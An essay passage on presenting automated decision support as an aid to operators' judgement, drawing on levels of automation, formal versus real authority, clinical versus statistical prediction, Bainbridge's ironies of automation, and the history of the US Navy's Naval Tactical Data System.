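# Presenting automated decision support as an aid to skilled judgement: effects on acceptance and authority

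## What it means to call a machine an aid to judgement

Decision support refers to machines that calculate, predict or recommend for a person who formally makes the decision. Their builders have often told operators, the trained people who make those decisions, that the machine will assist their judgement and not replace it. In 1962 some of the officers due to command the US Navy's new guided missile frigates visited the office developing the Naval Tactical Data System, a shipboard computer system for managing air defence, and announced that no computer was going to tell them what to do. According to Boslaugh's memoir of the project, *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*, the staff replied that the system was an aid to the officers' judgement and would never fire their weapons on its own.

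That reply said the computer did not fire missiles, which a captain could verify. The reply also called the computer "an aid to their judgement", which is less precise because the phrase can refer to what the machine computes, who approves the result, who keeps their job or who is responsible for a mistake.

### Four claims in one assurance

A claim about function describes how the work is divided. The machine plots, estimates or ranks, and the operator does the rest. Engineers designing remotely controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s distinguished two ways a computer could assist. It could relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend the operator by making possible what an unaided person could not do. In both cases, the computer and the operator share the task. Once a computer takes over a task completely, it can serve as a back-up in case the operator fails, or it can replace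 the operator.

Decision rights are about permission. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI systems, treats authority as specific to each action. Someone may have permission to recommend but not to execute, or to stop a process but not to redirect it. Telling operators that they "remain in charge" therefore does little to define their authority unless someone also specifies which actions they may take.

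Employment is also separate from authority, since an organisation can dismiss half its operators and leave the rest with the same rights of approval. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models when AI takes over work inside organisations, distinguishes the two. It compares the effective costs of human and AI agents for a given task, and leaves open which of them holds formal authority and whether a manager retains final responsibility.

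Calling a machine an aid also raises the question of who is to blame when something goes wrong. The automation chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors standard (FAA's *Automation*) forbids designs that remove the user from command, because automation can fail and because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. On the second reason, users need control because they are responsible. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* describes responsibility without control, where approval becomes a formality and the person who gave it is blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

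An invented ambulance service shows how one of these claims can hold while another fails. The service has twelve dispatchers and buys a program that estimates travel times and suggests which ambulance to send. The managers promise that the program will assist the dispatchers and not replace them. Two years later, no ambulance moves without a dispatcher's approval, so the managers have kept their promise about decision rights. But they have left four posts empty as people retired, and eight dispatchers now handle the calls that twelve used to, which breaks the promise about jobs. The managers could instead have kept all twelve dispatchers and let the program send ambulances by itself at night. In either case, a dispatcher's name is in the log, and an inquiry into a late ambulance will probably start with that person.

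### Acceptance, reliance and override

Acceptance means willingness to have and use a system. Researchers measure it by attitude, stated intention or actual use, and these can differ. The 1962 captains were free to dislike their computer, but Boslaugh adds that captains who refused to use it would probably have lost their command immediately, which the office did not mention. Use under orders reveals little about attitude. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley define use as the *voluntary* activation or disengagement of automation. They write that trust, mental workload and risk all influence use, but that it is difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

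Reliance, a narrower term, means acting on the machine's output in a particular case. It is appropriate when the operator follows correct output and rejects incorrect output. An override is the operator's decision to change or reject the output.

A dispatcher who likes the ambulance program and follows every suggestion gets a perfect score for acceptance and repeats all of the program's mistakes. Parasuraman and Riley call this overreliance misuse and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The FAA describes two errors that come from it. In an error of omission, the operator fails to notice a problem that the automation has missed. In an error of commission, the operator accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it, or despite contradictory information. The tendency behind both is usually called automation bias. According to the FAA standard, early training may reduce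 errors of commission among people new to a system, but is less likely to help with omissions or with the errors of experts. The opposite failure is disuse, in which operators ignore the automation or switch it off. A low acceptance score may be a sign of disuse or of a bad machine.

Operators trust a machine that performs well, but the FAA warns that constant high reliability can make them watch it less carefully. A more reliable machine may therefore gain more acceptance while weakening the human check that its designers promised to preserve. Trust also falls abruptly after a failure and recovers slowly, so the results of an acceptance survey depend partly on when the last failure occurred.

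### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for describing how much a machine does comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms and sensors. Its ten levels, in the FAA's plain wording, are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the machine does |
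|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out an option once the operator approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own rules call for it |
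| 10 | Acts with no human involvement |

The FAA defines decision aids as systems that support human decision-making, for instance by narrowing the alternatives to a few (level 3 on this scale) or suggesting a preferred one (level 4). It advises designers not to go beyond suggesting a preferred option where uncertainty and risk are greater. Designers and managers can still call a machine at level 5 or 6 an aid, because a person can refuse what it proposes.

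A single number cannot show which parts of a task are automated, however. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. The ambulance program acquires information when it reads the position of every vehicle, analyses it when it estimates travel times, chooses when it picks a vehicle and acts when it transmits the order. A service could automate the first two functions completely and leave the others to people, and most dispatchers would call the result an aid.

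A program that leaves the choice to a dispatcher can still steer it. Suppose the program hides any ambulance whose crew's shift ends within fifteen minutes. The dispatcher still chooses, but from a list that may leave out the nearest ambulance because of a rule somebody else wrote. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* makes the general point that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives appear can shape a decision without having any right to approve it.

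Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than expected. Critics object that the scale allows only for cases in which more automation means less human control. The scale works best for describing the machine's part in a task, while a theory about companies is more useful for describing the operator's part.

### Formal and real authority

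Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects that their divisions propose. The gap arises when a superior knows much less than a subordinate. The superior can still reverse the subordinate's decision, but has good reason not to, since the replacement might be worse.

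Their model has a superior and a subordinate who look for a project. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and then picks the best one, worth *B*. If the superior learns nothing, the subordinate may still have found something, with probability *e*, and recommends a personal favourite. That favourite is worth α*B* to the superior on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of investigating, the superior expects

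*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The subordinate has real authority whenever the superior is uninformed and the subordinate is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. The superior investigates up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

As the subordinate becomes better informed (higher *e*) or more closely aligned (higher α), the left side shrinks, and so does the effort that the superior puts into checking. The superior checks less because checking a good subordinate brings less benefit, not out of laziness.

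Much of this carries over when the operator is the superior and the machine is the subordinate. A program has no career interests, so α instead measures how close its recommendations come to the best choice, given its errors and omissions. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* argues that AI's consequences for authority depend on who can evaluate the outputs, recognise exceptions and bear responsibility.

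Aghion and Tirole find that a superior may gain by giving formal authority away, because subordinates who cannot be overruled work harder to find good projects. This part of the theory does not transfer to a program, which needs no such encouragement, though its operator might. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study an organisation that can give the decision to a person or to an AI whose choices fit its aims better. If the organisation wants the person to keep making the effort to learn about the options, it is more likely to let the person decide and invests less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) summarises their concern as the danger that people who rely on an AI system will metaphorically fall asleep at the wheel.

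Two of Aghion and Tirole's results apply directly to the ambulance service, and one concerns overload. A superior with *m* identical subordinates has to divide attention among them, and the condition above becomes (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*mE*). If the quality of the recommendations stays the same, so does *mE*, and the chance of being informed about any one recommendation is therefore inversely proportional to the number of recommendations. The same reasoning applies to a dispatcher handling calls. When twelve dispatchers become eight, each handles 50% more calls, and the chance of an informed judgement on any one call drops by a third. Breaking the promise about jobs has therefore partly broken the promise about decision rights, although the rules on approval haven't changed.

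The other result is that a shorter deadline leads to a more cursory check if the superior can start investigating only after a proposal arrives. When proposals are usually good enough, the superior approves them without checking at all.

Now set the same program at three levels of automation, under a rule book that reads throughout: "The dispatcher decides which ambulance goes."

At level 2, the screen lists every free ambulance with its travel time, and the dispatcher uses these times to help choose one. The dispatcher has to compare the ambulances because the system doesn't send one on its own, and while doing so may remember that a bridge is closed or that one crew has a midwife aboard.

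At level 5, the screen shows one ambulance and a button. The dispatcher can agree with a click, but has no grounds to refuse without calling up the other vehicles and comparing them while a frightened caller is on the line. As a result, the program determines which ambulance goes on most calls.

At level 6, the ambulance leaves after ten seconds unless the dispatcher cancels. If the dispatcher is busy with another caller and doesn't see the case, the rule book still treats the dispatch as their decision. They keep the right to refuse, but to use it they must now notice the case, understand it and object within ten seconds.

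At the next level up, the ambulance is already on the road when the dispatcher hears of it, and turning it round takes minutes. Aghion and Tirole call an arrangement like this contingent delegation, in which the superior steps in only when leaving the decision alone would do more harm than reversing it. At this level, formal authority has also started to move to the machine.

The level of automation does not determine real authority by itself. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces that receive identical recommendations. In one, staff can question them and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, they become default assignments, and employees must justify any override. Dispatchers at level 4 who must file a written explanation each time they disagree could easily have less control than dispatchers at level 6 who have two minutes to object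 in a quiet room. Dispatchers can also hand over decisions without losing control of them. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the deliberate restraint of a superior who intervenes only in important matters. A dispatcher may, for example, choose to leave routine hospital transfers to the program in order to study the cardiac arrests.

Real authority is difficult to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, studying whom the decisions benefit, and counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, though they caution that subordinates who expect a refusal may stop making proposals. Override counts have a different weakness when the subordinate is a machine. Control room staff may rarely overrule a program because it is nearly always right, or because they have no time to check whether it is.

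Courts face the same problem when they assign liability. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for holding directors more liable when they oversee fewer activities, because they have more real control over each one. By that reasoning, a dispatcher in the room of eight deserves less blame for a late ambulance than one in the room of twelve, even though both approved the dispatch under the same rule.

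## The theoretical case for and against keeping the expert in charge

An organisation might protect an operator's right to decide because it values that right in itself, or because it expects a trained person to make better decisions. Computer scientists and management scholars argued for decision support mainly on the second ground, between 1960 and the early 1980s. The main objections came from psychologists, some of whom had begun raising them before 1960.

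### From symbiosis to decision support

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, drew on notes he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did during the working time he regarded as thinking. He spent about 85% of that time getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He once spent hours making six sets of experimental results comparable, then needed only seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but his notes suggested that machines could take over most of the work while leaving people the part that needed them.

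Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would do the routine work between decisions. It would also evaluate suggested courses of action where there was enough basis for a formal analysis, but it would have a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. People would also handle very improbable situations. Licklider pointed out that the probabilities of these situations add up. For example, if a control room is exposed to 200 kinds of mishap, and each occurs independently in one shift out of 2,000, at least one will occur in nearly one shift out of ten.

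Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and he defended symbiosis as the best arrangement for the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

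In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He expected hunches and the human "feel for a situation" to remain useful alongside computers. His main illustration is an architect who works at a screen with a computer as "clerk". The architect specifies the walls and moves the building about five feet, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer never proposes a building, so the architect's authority is not in question.

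Business schools applied similar ideas to management. In 1966 Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, ran an experiment in which marketing and production managers used an interactive computer model to plan the production of laundry equipment, according to Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), he and Anthony Gorry described the decisions that such systems should serve, using Herbert Simon's division of decision-making into intelligence (noticing that a decision is needed), design (working out possible actions) and choice. Rules can handle all three phases of a structured decision, while one or two phases of a semi-structured decision still need human judgement. Power traces the term "decision support system" to the version of this paper that a journal published later that year.

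Gorry and Morton knew that the boundary between human and automated decisions moves. Reordering stock had once been the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did it better than most people, on average and for standard items. They denied that this meant replacing managers, because for every problem solved, ten more were waiting. They also noticed that building support systems speeds up the shift, since the analyst has to study how managers decide and turn their methods into rules. A manager who helps to build an aid may therefore be helping to automate the decision, whatever the designer has promised.

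By 1978 the assurance that the expert would stay in charge was part of the definition of decision support systems. That year Peter Keen and Scott Morton published the first book on these systems. Ittmann (1984), in *Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, quotes their view that computers should assist managers in semi-structured tasks, "support, rather than replace, managerial judgement", and improve the effectiveness of decisions rather than their efficiency. Benbasat and Nault (1987), in *Empirical Research in Decision Support and Expert Systems*, still defined the systems in nearly the same words.

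The definition rested on the argument that a manager and a machine together do better on some problems than either alone. Scott Morton (1978) illustrated this with chess in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*. The programs of the time gave a good player no serious opposition, so he imagined one that would support the player instead. It would supply great openings from a database and play the endgame itself by exhaustive search. In the middle game, it would suggest obvious moves and respond to the player's own ideas. He thought it highly likely that this would improve many people's chess. But this aid replaces the player in the endgame, and it leaves the middle game to a person only because programs played it badly. That reason no longer holds, because chess programs now play better than any human.

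Putting the promise into the definition also made it harder to test. Scott Morton's 1983 survey, *State of the Art of Research in Management Support Systems*, left out research that aimed mainly to replace managers. This excluded much of the work on expert systems, programs built to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, such as the medical advice programs of the 1970s. Research selected this way cannot show whether replacement would have worked better. In *Decision Support Systems* (1982), Ginzberg and Stohr complained that newer definitions focused on components and development methods and neglected the quality of decisions, very likely because quality is hard to measure. Their own definition covers situations where full automation is "not possible or not desirable". Better technology can make full automation possible, but whether it is desirable may depend on what people want from a decision-maker.

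### The broken leg

An operator can improve on a good machine by using information that the machine lacks. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. It may be sound for professors in general, but nobody can list in advance every accident that might keep one at home.

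The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. An ambulance dispatcher who knows a bridge is closed has the same kind of knowledge. A dispatcher who thinks a caller sounds too calm for a real emergency may also have noticed something useful, but nobody has counted how often that impression is right. Meehl and his later co-authors worried that experts treat too many impressions as broken legs.

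### Clinical and statistical prediction

The rest of Meehl's book compared two ways of combining the same information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the evidence over, perhaps in discussion with colleagues. In statistical or mechanical prediction, an equation, table or other fixed rule produces the answer. The statistical method equalled or beat the experts in all of the roughly 20 direct comparisons available by 1954, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

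The earliest comparison of expert and statistical prediction was a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable or unfavourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of cases undecided, whereas the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

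In 1943 Theodore Sarbin tested whether extra information would help experts predict better than an equation. College counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, personal records and an interview, while the equation used only a college aptitude score and the student's high school record. The two did about equally well for women, but for men the equation explained 8% more of the variance in grades. The counsellors could have spotted a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the equation left out, but on average the extra information did not give them an advantage.

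In a 1941 study, Phyllis Wittman used a 30-item scale she had built to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. When her five outcome groups are weighted by size, the scale was right for about 81% of the patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Yet many of the scale's items were themselves clinical judgements, some quite speculative, so the psychiatrists' observations were valuable when the scale combined them. This suggests that the expert should supply the evidence and a rule should produce the final judgement, which is a different division of labour from the one Licklider proposed.

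Grove and Meehl also summarise a much larger analysis of 136 studies and 617 comparisons. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as a hit rate of 60% against 50%.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinical prediction clearly better | 8 |

In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. The experts' training and experience made little or no difference to how well they did compared with the formula. The eight studies in which the experts did better had no obvious feature in common. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%. These methods did substantially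 better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even equations with equal weights can predict well if someone has chosen sensible variables. Grove and Meehl cite this among a large body of work in which equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, did remarkably well. In their own collection, however, properly weighted equations did better than simple sums.

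Grove and Meehl reject the common reply that professionals need not choose between an equation and their own judgement because they use both. Suppose an equation predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well, while the admissions committee, looking at the same facts, predicts the opposite. The school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Calling the equation an aid to the committee establishes who will make the choice, but gives the committee no reason to think that its own prediction is better.

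These studies have limits as evidence about operators. They concern human behaviour and health, such as parole violations, job success and diagnosis. Grove and Meehl accept that nobody can use a formula that does not exist. Building one requires past cases with known outcomes, and a naval officer facing a new kind of attack may have none.

The comparisons set an expert working alone against a formula working alone, on the same people. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which the experts could decline to predict while the formula had to cover everyone, because experts might have done better simply by avoiding the difficult cases. That rule was fair for their purpose, but an operator who can override the formula does choose when to intervene. Someone who predicts worse than the formula overall could still improve on it by intervening only in "broken leg" cases, where they know a decisive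 fact that the formula leaves out.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Operators also have to stay skilled enough to recognise those cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to prevent this. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

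In 1960, Licklider wrote that operators in some large computer-centred systems were mainly responsible for functions that had proved infeasible to automate, and that the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped". He did not consider these systems symbiotic.

People are bad at monitoring for long periods. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated observers could not maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. Taking over is also hard, because operators build up skill and knowledge of a process by controlling it and lose them when they stop. They are also likely to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

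The loss of skill caused by automation may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge observed that the people then monitoring automated plants had learned the work by doing it manually, and that later operators would not have. A trial that uses experienced operators can therefore make a system look safer than it will be once they retire.

If a computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its answer in time by repeating the work. The operator can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. An operator who disagrees has to overrule a machine installed because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

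Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly take manual control, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Engelbart had treated training as one of the four means of augmenting a person, along with tools, language and methods. An organisation that buys a machine to save on labour may be reluctant to pay for training.

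Her argument rests on earlier research and industrial experience, and she gives no general rate at which skills decay. It also applies to some machines called aids more than others. A dispatcher who approves one suggested ambulance after another gets very little practice, unlike Engelbart's architect, who designs all day.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions, each between two options, and gets 900 right. An operator then reverses 100 of the machine's decisions. Because there are only two options, each reversal either corrects an error or creates one. If 40 of the 100 were machine errors, the operator corrects 40 decisions and spoils 60, so the number of correct decisions falls to 880. If 60 were errors, it rises to 920.

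More generally, let the machine get *C* decisions right and the operator reverse *R* of its outputs, of which *w* were wrong. The number of right decisions becomes

*C* + *w* − (*R* − *w*) = *C* + 2*w* − *R*.

This is larger than *C* only if *w* is larger than *R*/2, so overriding helps only when more than half of the reversed outputs were wrong.

| Machine errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Total right out of 1,000 |
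|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 820 |
| 40 | 60 | 880 |
| 50 | 50 | 900 |
| 60 | 40 | 920 |

The top row shows what an operator could expect from choosing cases at random, since the machine is wrong 10% of the time. To break even, the operator has to choose cases where the machine is wrong 50% of the time. Experimenters have since measured how often people achieve this.

A more accurate machine makes the test harder to pass. The operator in the bottom row catches 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly reverses 40 of its 900 right outputs, or about 4.4%. If both rates stay the same with a machine that is right 990 times out of 1,000, the operator corrects six errors but wrongly reverses 44 right outputs, so the total falls from 990 to 952. The operator's interventions used to help and now do harm on balance, even with no loss of skill. If Bainbridge is right, the operator's skill will decline as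 well.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. Suppose a program sorts emergency calls into those that need an ambulance and those that don't, and that failing to send a needed ambulance is nine times as bad as sending one needlessly. A dispatcher who sends ambulances against the program's advice does more good than harm if the program was wrong in more than one in ten of those cases. Cancelling ambulances that the program recommended does more good than harm only if the program was wrong in more than nine in ten cases. A sensible rule might therefore make it easy to add an ambulance and difficult to cancel one.

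The threshold is higher when there are more than two options, because rejecting the wrong ambulance does not identify the right one. If the dispatcher finds the right replacement only half the time, more than two-thirds of the rejected suggestions must have been wrong for the total number of correct choices to increase.

A count of 1,000 decisions also leaves out learning. Operators get some practice when they work through a case to challenge the machine. If someone records the reasons for overrides, programmers can also learn what the model lacks. Grove and Meehl suggest improving a formula by adding the kinds of data that clinicians say they used when they beat it. For instance, once the program receives reports of closed bridges, dispatchers have one less reason to overrule it.

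Finally, the total number of errors does not show who is accountable for them. A hospital or a navy may accept a few extra errors in order to have a person who can explain a decision and take responsibility for it. Meehl's evidence is about accuracy, so it cannot refute that preference.

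## Naval fire control and the Naval Tactical Data System

By 1962 the US Navy had been aiming its guns with mechanical computers for more than forty years. Captains relied on them because working out the aim by hand was too slow against a moving target. The machine did the arithmetic, and officers compared its answer with what they could see and corrected it. The Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) came with a promise that officers would stay in charge in much the same way, but it was built to handle attacks too fast and too large for them to check its answers like this.

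### The Ford rangekeeper

The engineer Hannibal Ford designed a mechanical rangekeeper for the Navy during the First World War, and the company he founded was still building naval fire control computers in the 1960s. A shell fired at a distant ship may spend half a minute in the air, so the guns have to point at where the ship will be when the shell lands, which the rangekeeper predicted.

Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Surface Fire Control Problem*, a chapter of a Navy textbook, sets out the calculation. The crew measures the target's range (its distance) and bearing (its direction), and estimates its course and speed. The machine then splits the motion of each ship into a part along the line of sight and a part across it. Let *Y*ₒ and *Y*ₜ be the speeds of the firing ship and the target along the line, and *X*ₒ and *X*ₜ their speeds across it. A speed counts as positive if it lengthens the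 range or swings the bearing to the right. The range then changes at the rate

*dR* = *Y*ₒ + *Y*ₜ,

and the bearing changes at

*dB* = 1,936(*X*ₒ + *X*ₜ)/*R*

minutes of arc per second, with speeds in knots and the range *R* in yards. Two ships steaming straight at each other at 30 knots close at 60 knots, or about 34 yards a second. If the shell flies for 30 seconds, the range shrinks by about 1,000 yards before it lands.

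The rangekeeper used these rates to keep updating the target's last measured range and bearing, so it had a current position for the target even when smoke interrupted the measurements. It also multiplied the rates by the shell's time of flight to predict where the target would be when the shell arrived. After further corrections for wind, the flight of the shell and the tilt of the deck, the gun crews received the angles at which to point the guns.

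The target's course and speed were the weakest inputs, since the crew could only estimate them. The rangekeeper displayed its generated range and bearing, so the crew could compare them with fresh readings from the rangefinder and sights. If the crew's estimate of the target's closing speed was five knots too high, the generated range would drift from the observed range by 2.8 yards a second, or about 170 yards after a minute. Drift in range indicated an error along the line of sight, and drift in bearing indicated an error across it. The operators used both to adjust the estimated course and speed until the generated and observed values continued to match, which they could do before firing. Once the guns had fired, spotters watched where the shells fell and officers entered further corrections.

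Students learned from the textbook that "these machines can not think" and that a solution could be no more accurate than the information they put in. The Navy also wanted operators of its later Computer Mark 1, which could aim at aircraft as well as ships, to study the mechanism itself. The Navy reasoned that people who understood how the instrument worked would have confidence in it and in their own handling of it. They would know, for example, whether switching a crank from manual to automatic could change the machine's output violently and endanger the crew. Operators who had only memorised the instructions were more likely to overlook signs of trouble.

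That kind of confidence depended on being able to catch the machine's mistakes. A trained crew could do this while following one target and receiving observations throughout, but a fleet under attack from dozens of jets could not check each aircraft in the same way.

### Too many aircraft to plot by hand

By the end of the Second World War, radar was producing more data than ships could use. According to Boslaugh, Admiral Ernest King complained in October 1945 that slow and incomplete displays made it hard for the human mind to grasp the whole situation. He asked for a way to present radar information automatically so that people could act on it.

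Sailors were still plotting aircraft by hand. One read a radar blip's range and bearing aloud, and another marked the position in grease pencil on a large transparent screen, writing backwards so that officers on the other side could read the marks. The team worked out each aircraft's course and speed from successive positions. Each ship covered one wedge of the sky and reported its plots to the others by voice radio.

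In Royal Navy exercises in 1948, this method coped with about 12 simultaneous raids by fast jets. It failed above 20, no matter how experienced the teams were or how many people worked together. In similar American exercises in 1950, ships failed to record a quarter of the attackers and assigned weapons to only about three-quarters of those they did record. That left about 44% of the attackers with no weapon assigned to them.

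Boslaugh takes these figures second-hand from a book published in 1991. Graf's *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System* (1964), prepared for a National Academy of Sciences committee, describes the same problem but gives no such figures. It reports that grease pencils and voice reports could leave a ship's combat information centre, the room where its crew followed the battle, saturated and confused.

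### What the digital system took over

The Navy first tried analogue computers, which were unreliable or could handle too few targets. It also rejected a plan to put digital computers aboard one "master ship" that would process data for the rest of the fleet, because the other ships could not have operated alone. Two officers, Irvin McNally and Edward Svendsen, wrote the technical requirements for NTDS in 1955. Each ship would have its own computers and exchange information with the others by radio.

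Operators still found the blips on radar screens and entered them at consoles. The computers calculated course and speed, stored the results and displayed each aircraft as a symbol. They also ranked the threats and recommended a weapon for each. They could generate steering commands for fighters and send them by data link. The system described as an "aid" therefore organised the evidence, proposed a choice and in some cases directed an aircraft.

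*The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961), a student thesis at the Naval War College, explains the case for having a computer recommend weapons. Officers already knew the steps for comparing threats and assigning weapons, but a fast attack left them no time to work through those steps methodically, as a computer could.

The thesis also describes the weaknesses of command without computers. The information that reached a commander was likely to be out of date, and radio operators, plotters and evaluators might have introduced errors on the way. Under time pressure, the commander had to accept much of the staff's work without question. So captains who feared surrendering their judgement to a computer already had less real authority than their rank suggested. A computer could restore some of that authority by giving them a faster and more accurate picture.

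### The captains' refusal

The prospective captains who visited the project office in 1962 said they would take their new ships to sea but would not turn the system on. They especially objected to a computer firing their nuclear-armed missiles. The office assured them that the system would aid their judgement, but did not warn them that if they refused to use it, they would probably lose their commands and, Boslaugh adds, might be court-martialled.

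Navy Secretary John Connally and the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Arleigh Burke, were pressing to get the system as quickly as possible. Their reason, the fleet's failure in the air defence exercises, was top secret. Many officers therefore opposed NTDS without knowing how badly the manual method had performed.

The assurance in the project office's reply was already part of the Navy's own explanation of NTDS at least two years before the captains' visit. *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea*, a thesis from March 1961, describes the system as an aid to human decision that people could override at every critical point. It cites a February 1960 lecture at the college for the rule that a person must approve a weapon assignment before it becomes an order.

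The same thesis also makes a case for going beyond an aid, and lists assigning weapons to targets and, in ballistic missile defence, deciding to fire among the decisions that might be worth automating. People should be able to override such decisions, but perhaps only within a time limit, so that hesitation would not lose the time the machine had saved. A commander would need to understand and approve the program's rules, and would be responsible for the programmer's work much as for a subordinate's actions. So at least one officer who accepted that NTDS was an aid thought the Navy might later give up human approval of each decision.

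Boslaugh's story of the visit is harder to confirm. He wrote it decades later, and although he says "we" replied to the captains, he may not have been there and may have been retelling an office story. Graf's staffing chart appears to show Boslaugh leaving the Navy's postgraduate school in 1962 and then going to the computer contractor's plant in St Paul, Minnesota, where he recalls spending a year in *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat*. He names none of the captains, and when he describes the threat to their careers, he gives no example of a captain who lost a ship by refusing.

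The hostility is better documented. Graf reports an informal survey, early in development, in which naval officers opposed NTDS by 20 to 1. Many in the fleet saw it as a threat to the "divine right of command". Boslaugh, in *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System*, says that 95% of senior officers were adamantly opposed. He probably converted Graf's figure, since odds of 20 to 1 are about 95% and he cites Graf repeatedly. If so, he applied a survey of line officers in general to senior officers several years later.

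Graf also confirms that Burke's support was extremely important. But he interviewed people from the project, its laboratory and its contractors, so his study and the memoir share a point of view, and neither includes the captains' account. The memoir is good evidence of what the project's officers believed they were promising, particularly where documents from 1960 and 1961 agree with it. It cannot establish why the captains objected or whether the reply changed anyone's mind.

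### Ways to carry on without the computer

Senior officers also worried that the system would break down. In May 1961 the staff of the Pacific Fleet asked for a briefing after hearing that NTDS had too many parts to run for more than a few minutes. Critics had told them that ships with NTDS could not work with ships without it, and that a failure would leave the combat information centre unable to function.

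Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* describes the answer that Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh gave them. The consoles would work as ordinary radar displays even without a computer. Ships would keep their plotting boards, status boards and normal voice radio circuits for talking to other ships. Equipment at the test site had rarely failed, and technicians usually needed about 15 minutes to repair it.

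These were promises about equipment, which the staff could check by walking through a ship. They also gave a captain an alternative to trusting the computer. But switching to the plotting boards meant returning to the method that had collapsed when more than 20 raids arrived at once. The boards could get a ship through a quiet watch or a short breakdown. A captain could still choose to use them in a mass attack, but would probably lose the battle.

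The first ships with NTDS had a separate weapons direction system as another safeguard. It usually had three consoles for entering targets from the search radars, one for assigning them to missiles or guns, and one for loading and firing missiles. NTDS could pass targets to this system, but its operators could also find targets themselves, so they could still direct the ship's weapons if the NTDS program failed. The project's officers considered this arrangement the best way to introduce an unproven computer without putting the weapons at risk.

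At the end of the briefing, Stoutenburgh was asked whether he had any concerns. He said his main one was that the fleet's big ships stood no chance against a massed Soviet air attack. He expected an angry response, but a staff officer quietly asked when those ships would get NTDS. Stoutenburgh described this exchange in a 1988 letter, which gives no way to separate the effect of the reassurance from that of the warning. It does suggest that hearing about the danger could interest officers in the system without their hearing anything more about their own judgement.

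### Moving the firing key

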